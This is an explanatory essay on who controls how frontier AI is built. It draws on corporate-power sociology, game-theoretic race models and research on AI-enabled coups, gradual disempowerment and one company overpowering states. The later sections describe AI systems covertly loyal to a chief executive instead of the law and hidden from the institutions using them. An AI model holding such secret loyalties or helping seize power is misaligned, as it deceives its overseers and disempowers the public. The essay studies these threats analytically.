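# Who decides how frontier AI is built: companies, investors, security agencies and the limits of changing leaders

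## The people and organisations that decide how frontier AI is built

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. Few organisations have enough compute (chips and data-centre capacity) to train it. As of December 2026, three American companies offer the public the strongest models: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer Elon Musk founded, also train large models, as do several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

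Investors, suppliers, government security bodies and staff all have some power over these developers. Investors fund growth that sales do not yet cover. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. Suppliers provide the compute. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle rent out data centres full of them. Government security bodies buy AI systems, test them and restrict where the technology may go. In the United States, they include the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department office that licenses chip exports. The staff are the researchers and engineers who know how to train a frontier model and whom rivals would be glad to hire. One company can have several of these roles. Google develops its own models, designs chips, rents out data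 centres and owns part of Anthropic, a direct competitor.

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on the global governance of AI, Chesterman (2026) writes that the main chokepoints (compute, cloud services, model development and deployment) lie with a small number of firms in a few countries, under the control of "a handful of men". He accepts that governments still have power, since they can regulate markets, restrict supplies and impose costs. But company executives, not officials, make many of the most important decisions.

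### Five choices that make up the trajectory

The course of frontier AI, its trajectory, is too broad a thing to measure whole. Five choices give a workable yardstick:

- **Speed of scaling:** how fast a developer increases the compute behind each new model.
- **Timing of release:** when a finished model goes out to customers, and how long the developer holds it back for testing.
- **Safeguards:** the tests, monitoring and built-in restrictions that a developer applies before and after release.
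- **Permitted customers and uses:** who may use the model, and for what. In early 2026 Anthropic fell into a public dispute with the Department of Defense because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that the military not use Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.
- **Willingness to pause:** whether a developer would stop or slow its work on more capable systems, alone or together with others.

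Chesterman's list of consequential decisions (what companies build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when they release it) covers many of the same things. The yardstick leaves out a lot, such as who profits from AI and who loses work to it. It is also strict, so a new chief executive who reorganises the company and replaces half the management has not changed the trajectory if the company still trains models at the same pace and sells them to the same customers under the same rules.

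Outsiders can observe some of these choices better than others. Release dates are public, and spending on data centres gives a rough idea of scaling. Outsiders can judge willingness to pause only when pausing would mean giving something up, so a speech in favour of slowing down is weak evidence of it.

### Owning, controlling, supplying and ordering

People often say that someone "controls" an AI company when they mean one of four different things.

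Ownership is a claim on a company's profits and assets, usually with a vote at shareholders' meetings. Control is the power to choose the board of directors, which directs the company and can dismiss its chief executive. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means drew this distinction in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). *Berle and Means revisited* (Mizruchi, 2004) recounts how they examined the 200 largest American non-financial corporations of 1929. They found no owner with as much as a fifth of the stock in 88 of the firms (44 percent), and classed these firms as controlled by their managers, meaning directors and senior officers together. The largest owner held a majority in only 11 percent of the 200.

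In 1974 the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin objected that Berle and Means had merely failed to identify who controlled nearly half of the 88 firms, which does not show that nobody did. By his count, managers clearly controlled no more than 23 percent of the 200 firms. The same objection applies to AI companies whose shares do not trade publicly, because outsiders may not be able to see who owns them. Special share classes and trusts can further separate voting power from financial stake. For example, the founders of Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta hold shares that carry more votes than other people's shares.

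Dependence is a third source of power over an organisation, and it requires neither shares nor votes. One organisation depends on another to the extent that it needs something the other controls and cannot get it elsewhere. Berle and Means also gave the example of a bank that dictates policy to a company deeply in its debt. A cloud provider has similar power if it can decide how much computing capacity a developer gets next year.

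Legal authority differs from other kinds of influence because a company faces penalties if it refuses. To use it, a government needs a law that applies, a company within its reach, and officials who will enforce the rule. Chesterman gives the example of the controls that the Biden administration placed in January 2025 on the weights of certain advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping and adapting controls on advanced chips. By October 2026 it had provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but companies' participation was voluntary. A company can in principle decline such an arrangement, but it may be reluctant to refuse a government that is also a large customer and a possible regulator.

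Any of these four holds may bring a decision right, which is the power to make or block a particular choice. A decision right rarely covers all five choices. For example, a chip supplier can slow a developer's scaling but have no say over its safeguards. A defence ministry may win a change in permitted uses but have no influence on how fast the developer scales up its next model.

### Interlocks and the power elite

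In research on companies, an interlock is a director who sits on the boards of two corporations. Who Rules America's *Interlocking Directorates in the Corporate Community* reports that in 2005, 13 people linked Citigroup, then the largest American commercial bank, to 25 other corporations. None of the 25 was a bank, because American law forbids interlocks between companies in the same line of business. Rival AI developers in the United States therefore cannot simply share directors, and the ties between them mostly take other forms. Here the word covers any tie through which one organisation influences another's choices, including a shareholding, a supply contract or a security agreement.

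Unlike a conspiracy, an interlock does not need people to agree on a common plan. Suppose a chief executive considers holding back a model for six months of further tests. The company has promised to pay a cloud provider for capacity even if it goes unused. Its investors bought shares at a price that assumed fast growth, a government agency has a delivery date in its contract, and many engineers hold shares that they hope to sell at the next funding round. None of these parties has spoken to the others or opposes testing. Each asks only for what it expects under its own agreement, but together their demands make the delay very expensive.

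The best-known account of such a system is *The Power Elite*, by the American sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956). Mills argued that since the Second World War the leaders of large corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch had come to make the country's most important decisions together, while Congress fell to a middle level of power. He based this on the institutions' shared interests, their leaders' similar backgrounds and outlook, and the movement of people between top posts. John J. McCloy, for example, was president of the World Bank before he became chairman of the Chase National Bank in 1953, and his successor at the World Bank had been a senior vice-president at Chase. Mills thought such moves were most common where interests met, as between a contracting agency and its contractors.

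Mills denied that his idea depended on a "secret plot". The three hierarchies had grown towards one another for other reasons, and people who noticed the opportunity then used it. But once the arrangement existed, he wrote, its members planned and plotted within it. He described it as an uneasy coincidence of powers, with factions and clashes of ambition, and he warned against inferring anyone's policies from their origins and career alone.

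As proof of such a claim, the political scientists Robert Dahl and Nelson Polsby wanted to see actual disputes in which the same side regularly won. Their critics replied, according to Mizruchi, that the powerful can keep the most important questions from ever being disputed. Dahl and Polsby's test would miss a pause in AI development that no executive dares to propose. But the critics' argument, taken too far, would treat the lack of a proposal as evidence of power, even though it may be that nobody wants a pause.

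### Why suppliers of scarce resources gain influence

Mills described who held the top posts and why they tended to agree. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik asked why one organisation gives way to another. Their book *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) founded resource dependence theory. The theory's core is a rule from the sociologist Richard Emerson, which Nienhüser sets out in *Resource Dependence Theory* (2008). One party, A, depends more on another, B, the more it wants what B controls, and less the more easily it can get it elsewhere. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B.

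A resource is critical if an organisation could not function without it, even when it makes up a small part of total costs, so its price is a poor guide to the power of whoever controls it. A connection to the electricity grid is probably one such resource for AI companies. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists the threat to cut companies off from state-backed grids among the ways governments could restrain them.

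Dependence can also be mutual. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, use the example of General Motors, which could not easily get car bodies in volume from anyone but Fisher Body, while Fisher had no other buyer of comparable size. A cloud company that builds data centres for a single AI developer puts itself in Fisher's position. Singh and Reuel find the same two-way pattern between states and AI companies. Governments subsidise developers and shield them from antitrust law, but also fine them and restrict their exports. The companies strengthen governments with surveillance and military tools, but also weaken them by lobbying or threatening to move abroad.

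Pfeffer and Salancik expected managers to look for ways out of dependence, and Davis and Cobb rank these from least to most binding. The easiest is to keep alternative suppliers, as an AI developer does when it rents from several clouds or designs its own chips. Growing very large also helps, because governments hesitate to let such companies fail. Alliances and joint ventures are more binding. A company can also give a supplier or financier a board seat, which trades some independence for support. The most binding option is for the company to merge with the organisation it depends on.

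The same reasoning applies inside a company. Pfeffer and Salancik proposed that the units best able to deal with an organisation's critical problems gain power within it. In an AI company, this favours researchers as long as know-how is the scarcest resource. If electricity or government approval became scarcer, influence would probably pass to the people who can secure them.

Scholars disagree about how well the evidence supports the theory. Nienhüser judged it well confirmed. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, called it "more of an appealing metaphor than a foundation for testable empirical research". Davis and Cobb point out that the early tests compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for single firms. One result linked the number of interlocks between competitors to how concentrated their industry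 was, although the law had banned such interlocks since 1914. This was probably because the data put DuPont, Merck and Avon in one category, "chemicals". Nienhüser also concedes that Pfeffer and Salancik never worked out when an organisation will comply with a demand and when it will try to evade it. For AI, the theory is therefore a good guide to where pressure can come from, but a much poorer guide to whether a given company will yield.

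### Whether a tie shows influence

By the 1980s researchers had mapped board interlocks in many countries and found clear structures, but it was less clear what effect these had. Mizruchi (1996), in *What Do Interlocks Do?*, reviewed the field and the two main criticisms of it, and he is now associated with the bluntest complaint, the "so what?" question. Cronin (2011), in *Networks of corporate power revisited*, explains why a tie between boards does not by itself show influence. Boards may appoint people they met while raising money, or draw on a small pool of candidates, and either practice can produce a dense network without anyone controlling anyone else.

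If one company uses a shared director to control another, the two companies should appoint a new shared director when that one dies or retires. This is a rough test, but Mizruchi cites three studies from the late 1970s and early 1980s in which companies did so in only a small minority of cases.

Yet his own work found that companies with shared directors behaved more alike in politics than companies without them, and other researchers found that defences against hostile takeovers spread between companies through shared directors. Cronin reports many similar results, but much weaker ones for profits and everyday operations. Interlocks seem to spread ideas and habits more reliably than orders. A passive board is also not necessarily weak, because it may approve everything for years and still remove the chief executive when the company gets into trouble.

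A shared investor or a large cloud contract between two AI companies is therefore a reason to look further. Showing that the tie matters requires evidence that it changed one of the five choices.

### Steering or selection

Pfeffer and Salancik thought that individual leaders explain little of what organisations do, because circumstances leave them few options. In their account, outsiders with power over an organisation exert it largely through the choice of executives, and they prefer successors who will preserve that power. Dismissing a chief executive may change little in practice but still reassure investors that someone has acted. Mills gave leaders more weight. He wrote that the men at the top "are not merely following orders: they give the orders". But he too thought that the character of a few leaders could not explain public events.

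If leaders steer AI development, a new chief executive, board or president should bring a visible change in how fast companies scale, when they release models, what they guard against, whom they serve or whether they would stop. If the system selects and constrains its leaders, successors should make much the same choices as their predecessors, and those who try to do otherwise should give way or lose their posts. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because when investors and boards appoint only people who already share their aims, a new leader will change little, even if a very different person could have changed a great deal.

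## Models of a race that no competitor can slow alone

Competition is the most obvious way a system could constrain its leaders. A chief executive who expects a rival to press ahead regardless may see little point in holding back, and people in the industry raised this objection to slowing down in 2026. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to check whether this reasoning is consistent and what it assumes.

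### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to hold back or go ahead without knowing what the other will do. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a version with invented numbers. Building weapons costs a side one unit. The side with more weapons takes everything the other owns, which is worth ten units. Each cell shows A's result first and B's second.

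| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. A therefore does better by building in either case, and so does B. Both build and each loses 1, though each would have got 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can improve its result by changing only its own choice.

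The table does not include who leads each side, so a new leader of side A who faces the same payoffs will also build. The result changes only if someone changes the payoffs, for example by adding a penalty for building, or if the two sides find a way to bind themselves not to build.

### Capability, safety and enmity

In the arms race above, the worst outcome for a side is losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone and lets each competitor decide how much of that risk to run.

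In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

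The case that matters most here is the one in which every team knows every other team's capability. Take a leader with capability 0.9 and one rival with 0.7, a gap of 0.2. The leader wins as long as its safety level is at most 0.2 above the rival's. How much safety it can afford depends on what the rival would do:

- If the rival lets the leader win at safety level *s*, the rival's expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*).
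- If the rival overtakes, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − 0.2, and its expected payoff is that same number.
- The rival therefore stays behind if *s* × (1 − *e*) is at least *s* − 0.2, which simplifies to *s* ≤ 0.2 ÷ *e*.

The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is thus the capability gap divided by the rival's enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, that level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 against this milder rival, the rival would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.4 from overtaking but only 0.3 from staying behind.

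Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity. But only the rival's enmity enters the calculation above, so the two teams can be given different values to see how a change of chief at each would affect the risk. The results in this paragraph and the next extend the model and are not findings of the paper. If someone half as hostile takes over the rival, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 60 percent. If someone with no enmity takes over the leading team instead, it stays at 80 percent. Even a chief who does not care who wins would rather win with a safety level of 0.2 than see a rival win with none. Whenever the rival cuts its precautions, the leader can regain first place and still be 0.2 safer. Each of the leader's cuts therefore looks responsible to the chief who makes it, and the cuts continue until the rival has no precautions left to drop.

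This changes if the leading team's new chief can irrevocably promise complete safety before the rival chooses. A rival with an enmity of 1 would then win by setting its safety level just under 0.8. It would gain nothing by cutting further, so the chance of disaster would be about 20 percent. The leader would lose the race, but would prefer this outcome as long as its own enmity was below 0.75. So in this model a new chief of the leading team can matter a great deal, but only if they are willing to lose and can bind investors, the board and any successor to the promise, which few chief executives can do.

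### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also modeled what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, so a difference in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
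| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking in determining who wins. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. The paper's main remedy for crowding is to encourage teams to merge, which may make the race safer but would also leave the remaining decisions to fewer people.

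Surprisingly, teams in the model have less reason to cut safety when they know less about capabilities. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' cannot tell whether a small cut would put it ahead. This result depends on teams choosing once and never seeing how the others respond, so it is weak support for secrecy between real companies, which watch one another's releases and adjust.

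*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually come to understand a dangerous technology. At each step, either state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits. A very hostile state that is a little behind risks deploying a version it barely understands, because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can compete with less risk, and the shared danger falls. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a close race is always the most dangerous kind when capabilities are public. Export controls that hold a rival back could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the rival is and how far behind it already was.

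*Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes how safety research can backfire. When a powerful version of the technology becomes somewhat safer, a state that had been afraid to use it may go ahead, and the total risk can rise. This happens more easily between mildly hostile states, since very hostile ones would have used it anyway.

### How much competition could speed up development

These models treat competitors as teams or states, whereas the economist Li Gan modelled companies competing for a commercial prize. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each lab decides what share of its compute to devote to making models more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of every lab. Reaching the end of that period a year before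 a given competitor multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize over that competitor by 2.5.

Two things push a lab to go faster than the industry as a whole would choose. Speeding up endangers every lab, but the lab doing it weighs only the danger to itself. It also takes some of its rivals' chance at the prize, which doesn't benefit the industry overall. In Gan's main example, three labs acting as one would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.25 percentage points. A lab in the race would require a reduction of 8.3 points, 7.5 of them because of the contest for the prize.

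| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

If one lab slows down alone, it achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. A rule about safety research would not remove the pressure to race either. If every lab had to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the racing labs would put 75 percent into capability research instead of 50, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. Publishing every finding immediately would slow the labs as much as a common rule, since nobody could get ahead, but real companies publish late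 and keep some research private.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would choose that speed. These figures are therefore inputs, not results. The calculation shows how strongly the prize would have to reward speed for such a race to make sense to the companies, but it cannot show that they are racing. The other models have the same limitation. They can show that a mechanism is coherent, for instance that companies which all fear a disaster could still race into one, but finding out whether it operates in actual companies requires evidence of how those companies behave.

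### Races that both sides would rather avoid

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States and China face a trust dilemma over superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at nearly every mental task. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would want to race even if the other held back. In the paper's illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other side will do the same is greater than one in nine. Even very imperfect inspection of each other's data centres could then provide enough assurance.

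Katzke and Futerman start from an assumption made by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, a rival would have a strong motive to attack the project before it was finished, losing control of the system could be fatal to the country that built it, and whoever ran it could dominate their fellow citizens. They conclude that these dangers make winning worth much less than it seems.

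Much still depends on what each side expects of the other, as one of their own examples shows. A government believes it has a 10 percent risk of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent risk that its adversary will build one if it abstains. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned above all with its own survival would build. The argument is also about states, and a company would suffer only part of the harm from a war or from damage to democracy, so dangers that would deter a government may not deter a company's investors.

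*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government involvement. In its model, two firms continually adjust how fast they develop AI, and each can see how far the other has got. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle.

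The firms' behavior depends on the rate at which disaster threatens. In one of the paper's examples, safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms can at top speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as much as its rival's progress lowers them. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, mutual restraint cannot last, because either firm gains by racing. Above 1, mutual racing cannot last, because the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, either mutual racing or mutual restraint can last. Both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. At a rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced.

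A change of chief executive could matter most in this middle range, where both racing and restraint are possible and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A new chief whose promises the rival believes could help both firms move from racing to restraint, but only if the rival's chief responded. Here, unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, restraint is easier to sustain when firms can see each other's capabilities. If they can hide new capabilities until release, a firm that breaks an understanding can build a lead before the other notices.

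### Whether AI development is really a race

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, has argued for years that people call AI development an arms race without checking that the payoffs fit. In one of her variations on the game above, building also brings some chance that everyone loses everything. If that chance is 50 percent, each side does best by copying the other. Her numbers imply that building is better regardless of what the rival does only if the chance is below 45 percent, and that it is never better if the chance is above 90 percent. She invented the payoffs, so the exact percentages mean little, but they show how much the best choice depends on the chance of catastrophe, which experts disagree about widely.

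Grace also makes the bolder claim that slowing down can be the better choice even when the rival won't slow down. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre arrangement. The rival spends nothing on safety. Grace finds that the other side should still spend everything on safety, even though it then has no chance of winning. Half of its safety work also benefits the rival, and a rival's victory with some safety is better for it than its own victory with none. The result depends heavily on the share of safety work that reaches the rival, which would be lower if companies kept their methods secret. Grace thinks her models "probably aren't very good" and claims only that they are better than the intuition behind racing.

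In a 2023 article for Time, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because Bob might sprint, and would do it less carefully. The leading team in the worked example above reasons similarly. Grace added that racing may suit researchers and investors who seek fame or fortune even if it makes no sense for everyone else. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) separates what people do from what would benefit them. Cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates are racing, but that is no evidence that the horses contain treasure. The race is still real, but her argument weakens the excuse that a competitor had no choice and the assumption that nobody could persuade the others to stop.

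Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* (2025) that talk of a race between the United States and China for decisive advantage exaggerates what is happening and could bring such a race about. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. A company that opposes regulation has an interest in the story, which is a reason to check it but does not make it false. The objection also does not apply to the race in Gan's model, where labs compete with one another for customers and would hurry even if China had no AI industry.

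Rhetoric of this kind would make no difference in a strict prisoner's dilemma, because each side would build regardless of what it believed about the other. In a trust dilemma, though, believing that the other side is racing is reason enough to race. Leaders' beliefs about the danger also matter. Under Grace's payoffs, a leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent should build regardless of what the rival does, but a successor at the same company who puts it at 60 percent should hold back if the rival can be trusted to do the same.

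## How concentrated control of AI could become catastrophic

In the race models, a catastrophe means an AI system that fails or escapes control, harming the winner along with everyone else. But a race could also end with a system that works as intended and an owner nobody can overrule. Researchers have described several ways this could happen, including one that doesn't involve a seizure of power.

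### Where extreme concentration begins

Large companies and strong governments already have a great deal of power, so a definition of extreme power concentration needs criteria for what counts as extreme. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets three conditions: AI must help one actor or a small group acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. TSMC, which makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, has a lot of leverage but meets at most the first condition. It has not disempowered a majority, and others could in time build competing factories.

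*Extreme power concentration*, written by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, defines the extreme case more strictly, as one in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Even a successful coup in the most powerful country would fall short of this, because no single government makes all those decisions today. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, the group need not decide everything, as long as most people cannot resist or undo its decisions.

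How long concentrated control lasts also matters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of humanity but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its potential. It counts a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential. Entrenchment also matters most for whether new leaders would change anything, since nobody could install them under an entrenched order.

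### Rulers who no longer need people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) begins with an old limit on power, which is that rulers cannot do much alone. Its argument has four steps:

1. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and they can refuse.
2. AI may become able to do enough of their work that a refusal no longer stops anything.
3. The AI systems may obey particular people instead of the law. Leaders could order this openly, or someone could hide such a loyalty from the institutions that use the systems.
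4. A few people may have access to much better AI than anyone who would try to detect or resist them.

If all four hold, a small group could take over a state without broad support. 80,000 Hours illustrates the change in scale with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone who needs that many people has to convince them the work is acceptable.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that democracies seldom slide all the way into dictatorship and that mature ones almost never have coups. One likely reason is that seizing power has required many people's cooperation, so the historical record is a weaker guide to a future in which AI makes that cooperation unnecessary. The weakest part of the case for catastrophe is probably its assumption that armies and ministries would give AI systems real authority without adequate safeguards. They might refuse, although fear of a rival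 could rush them into it.

The third and fourth steps depend on ties between companies and the state. A developer would need a supply contract to put a system loyal to its chief executive into an army. Exclusive access also depends on government decisions, because a government that buys AI could insist on wider access or keep the best systems for itself. Investors matter less here and contribute mainly by financing development on a scale that few companies can reach.

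Something similar could happen inside a company. Stead and Hobbs point out that chief executives depend on boards and senior managers much as heads of state depend on generals and officials. If AI took over the research at an AI company, its researchers could no longer slow a project by threatening to leave.

### Institutions that drift away from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could lead to catastrophe without anyone plotting it. In its account, the economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to take part.

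AI that works better or more cheaply than people would directly weaken the influence people have because institutions need their labor. It would also weaken their influence as consumers and voters, because people without wages have little say as consumers, and officials who rely on AI may pay less attention to voters. Competition keeps this process going, since a company that keeps people in their jobs loses business to one that replaces them, and a state that hesitates may fall behind its rivals. People would eventually be unable to command resources or influence what happens to them, and may be unable to reverse this.

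A government that depends on taxes from its workers has a selfish reason to keep them productive and to listen to them. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and often answer to them less. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies could end up in the same position. Police and soldiers also check a government's power by sometimes refusing orders, which automated forces might not do.

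This need not put power in anyone's hands. Executives and ministers might also follow whatever their AI systems recommend because overruling those systems had become too damaging. That outcome would not meet either definition above, because both require a small group in control. It would become power concentration if a few owners kept control of their systems while everyone else lost influence.

80,000 Hours describes a mixture of the two in an invented scenario. The US government brings all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The leading developer, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal goes no further. Apex gets its way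 without a coup because the people who should supervise it rely on its products for information and advice.

The premise that the economy, the state and culture fail to correct one another depends more on such ties than the other premises do. A government struggles to restrain companies that fund its budget and run its offices. Investors matter more for the pace of adoption, because a chief executive who kept people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply would have to persuade shareholders to accept lower returns.

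The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would put up with this. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so in their account society slides towards disaster almost unopposed. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as something that opens a door, while people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička expects political mobilisation and serious conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI exists, because people act on what they think is coming.

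This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. It is a weaker answer to the claim that people would lose leverage, because strikes, boycotts and soldiers' refusals to obey orders work only while someone needs workers, customers and soldiers. Resistance would therefore have its best chance early, when the harm was still hard to see. Conflict would not necessarily spread power either, since governments often take more power in a crisis.

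### How a short lead could become a large one

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers a single company that becomes stronger than a state. Cotra starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Developers already use AI to find and repair software flaws that other AI systems could exploit. Auditors may come to need it to counter fraud, and armies may need it to counter other armies.

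This is fairly safe while several companies have similar systems. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a much larger lead in capability. For example, suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Its systems would be about 19 percent more capable if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

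At that point, both human institutions and rival AI systems might be unable to defend against the leader's AI. Police and armed forces would have to rely on the company they needed protection from. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, a government using that AI would in effect be full of the chief executive's agents. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

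Cotra sees "a good chance" that a few months' lead would widen in this way, but stresses that everything depends on how fast AI improves once it does its own research. 80,000 Hours lists several ways the premise could fail. The acceleration might never begin, or it might slow down and let others catch up. More companies might also be able to reach the frontier if giving models extra compute when they run came to improve them more than very expensive training does.

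Investors and suppliers matter more in this argument than in the one about coups. Automated research needs enormous amounts of compute, so a leading company could keep moving further ahead only if its investors kept funding it and its suppliers kept delivering. Either group could slow the company down, at least until it no longer needed them. The final step can happen only if the state lets its security services become reliant on one company.

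Governments would probably intervene before the private ruler in Cotra's story could take power. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks it much more likely that a government would take over AI companies partly or completely, with the executive branch controlling releases and largely setting the systems' goals. A company still has offices, staff and data centres within some government's reach. Nationalisation would prevent private rule, but it could concentrate just as much power in the government.

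### Whether fewer developers would restrain themselves

In the race models, adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous, which is a reason to want fewer developers. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single AI project, concedes that safety standards may be harder to coordinate when development is decentralised. Cotra also accepts that keeping several companies evenly matched would spread power but tighten the race, leaving each of them less room for safety work.

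The research group Forethought examined a strong version of this idea, in which Western countries combine their efforts to build AI that can match people at most mental work. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether this would be good or bad, but tentatively opposes a single project because of the risk of power concentration. Western developers would no longer race one another, but the essay warns that China might respond by trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead. Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote the essay, and both also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two works should not count as independent judgments.

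Developers can also be restrained without putting control of AI in fewer hands. In Gan's model, three separate labs under a common rule with no limit on delay are much safer than two labs that race, so most of the benefit comes from the rule, not from having fewer owners. Someone would have to enforce the rule and would gain power over every developer, but a body that can only stop or delay work is less dangerous than one that decides what the systems do.

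A merger into one project would also make the choice of leader matter more than it does among competing companies. With no domestic rival close behind, the leader could no longer say that someone else would go ahead anyway. The project might then slow down considerably under a cautious leader but not under a reckless one. At the same time, the leader would be becoming harder to remove.

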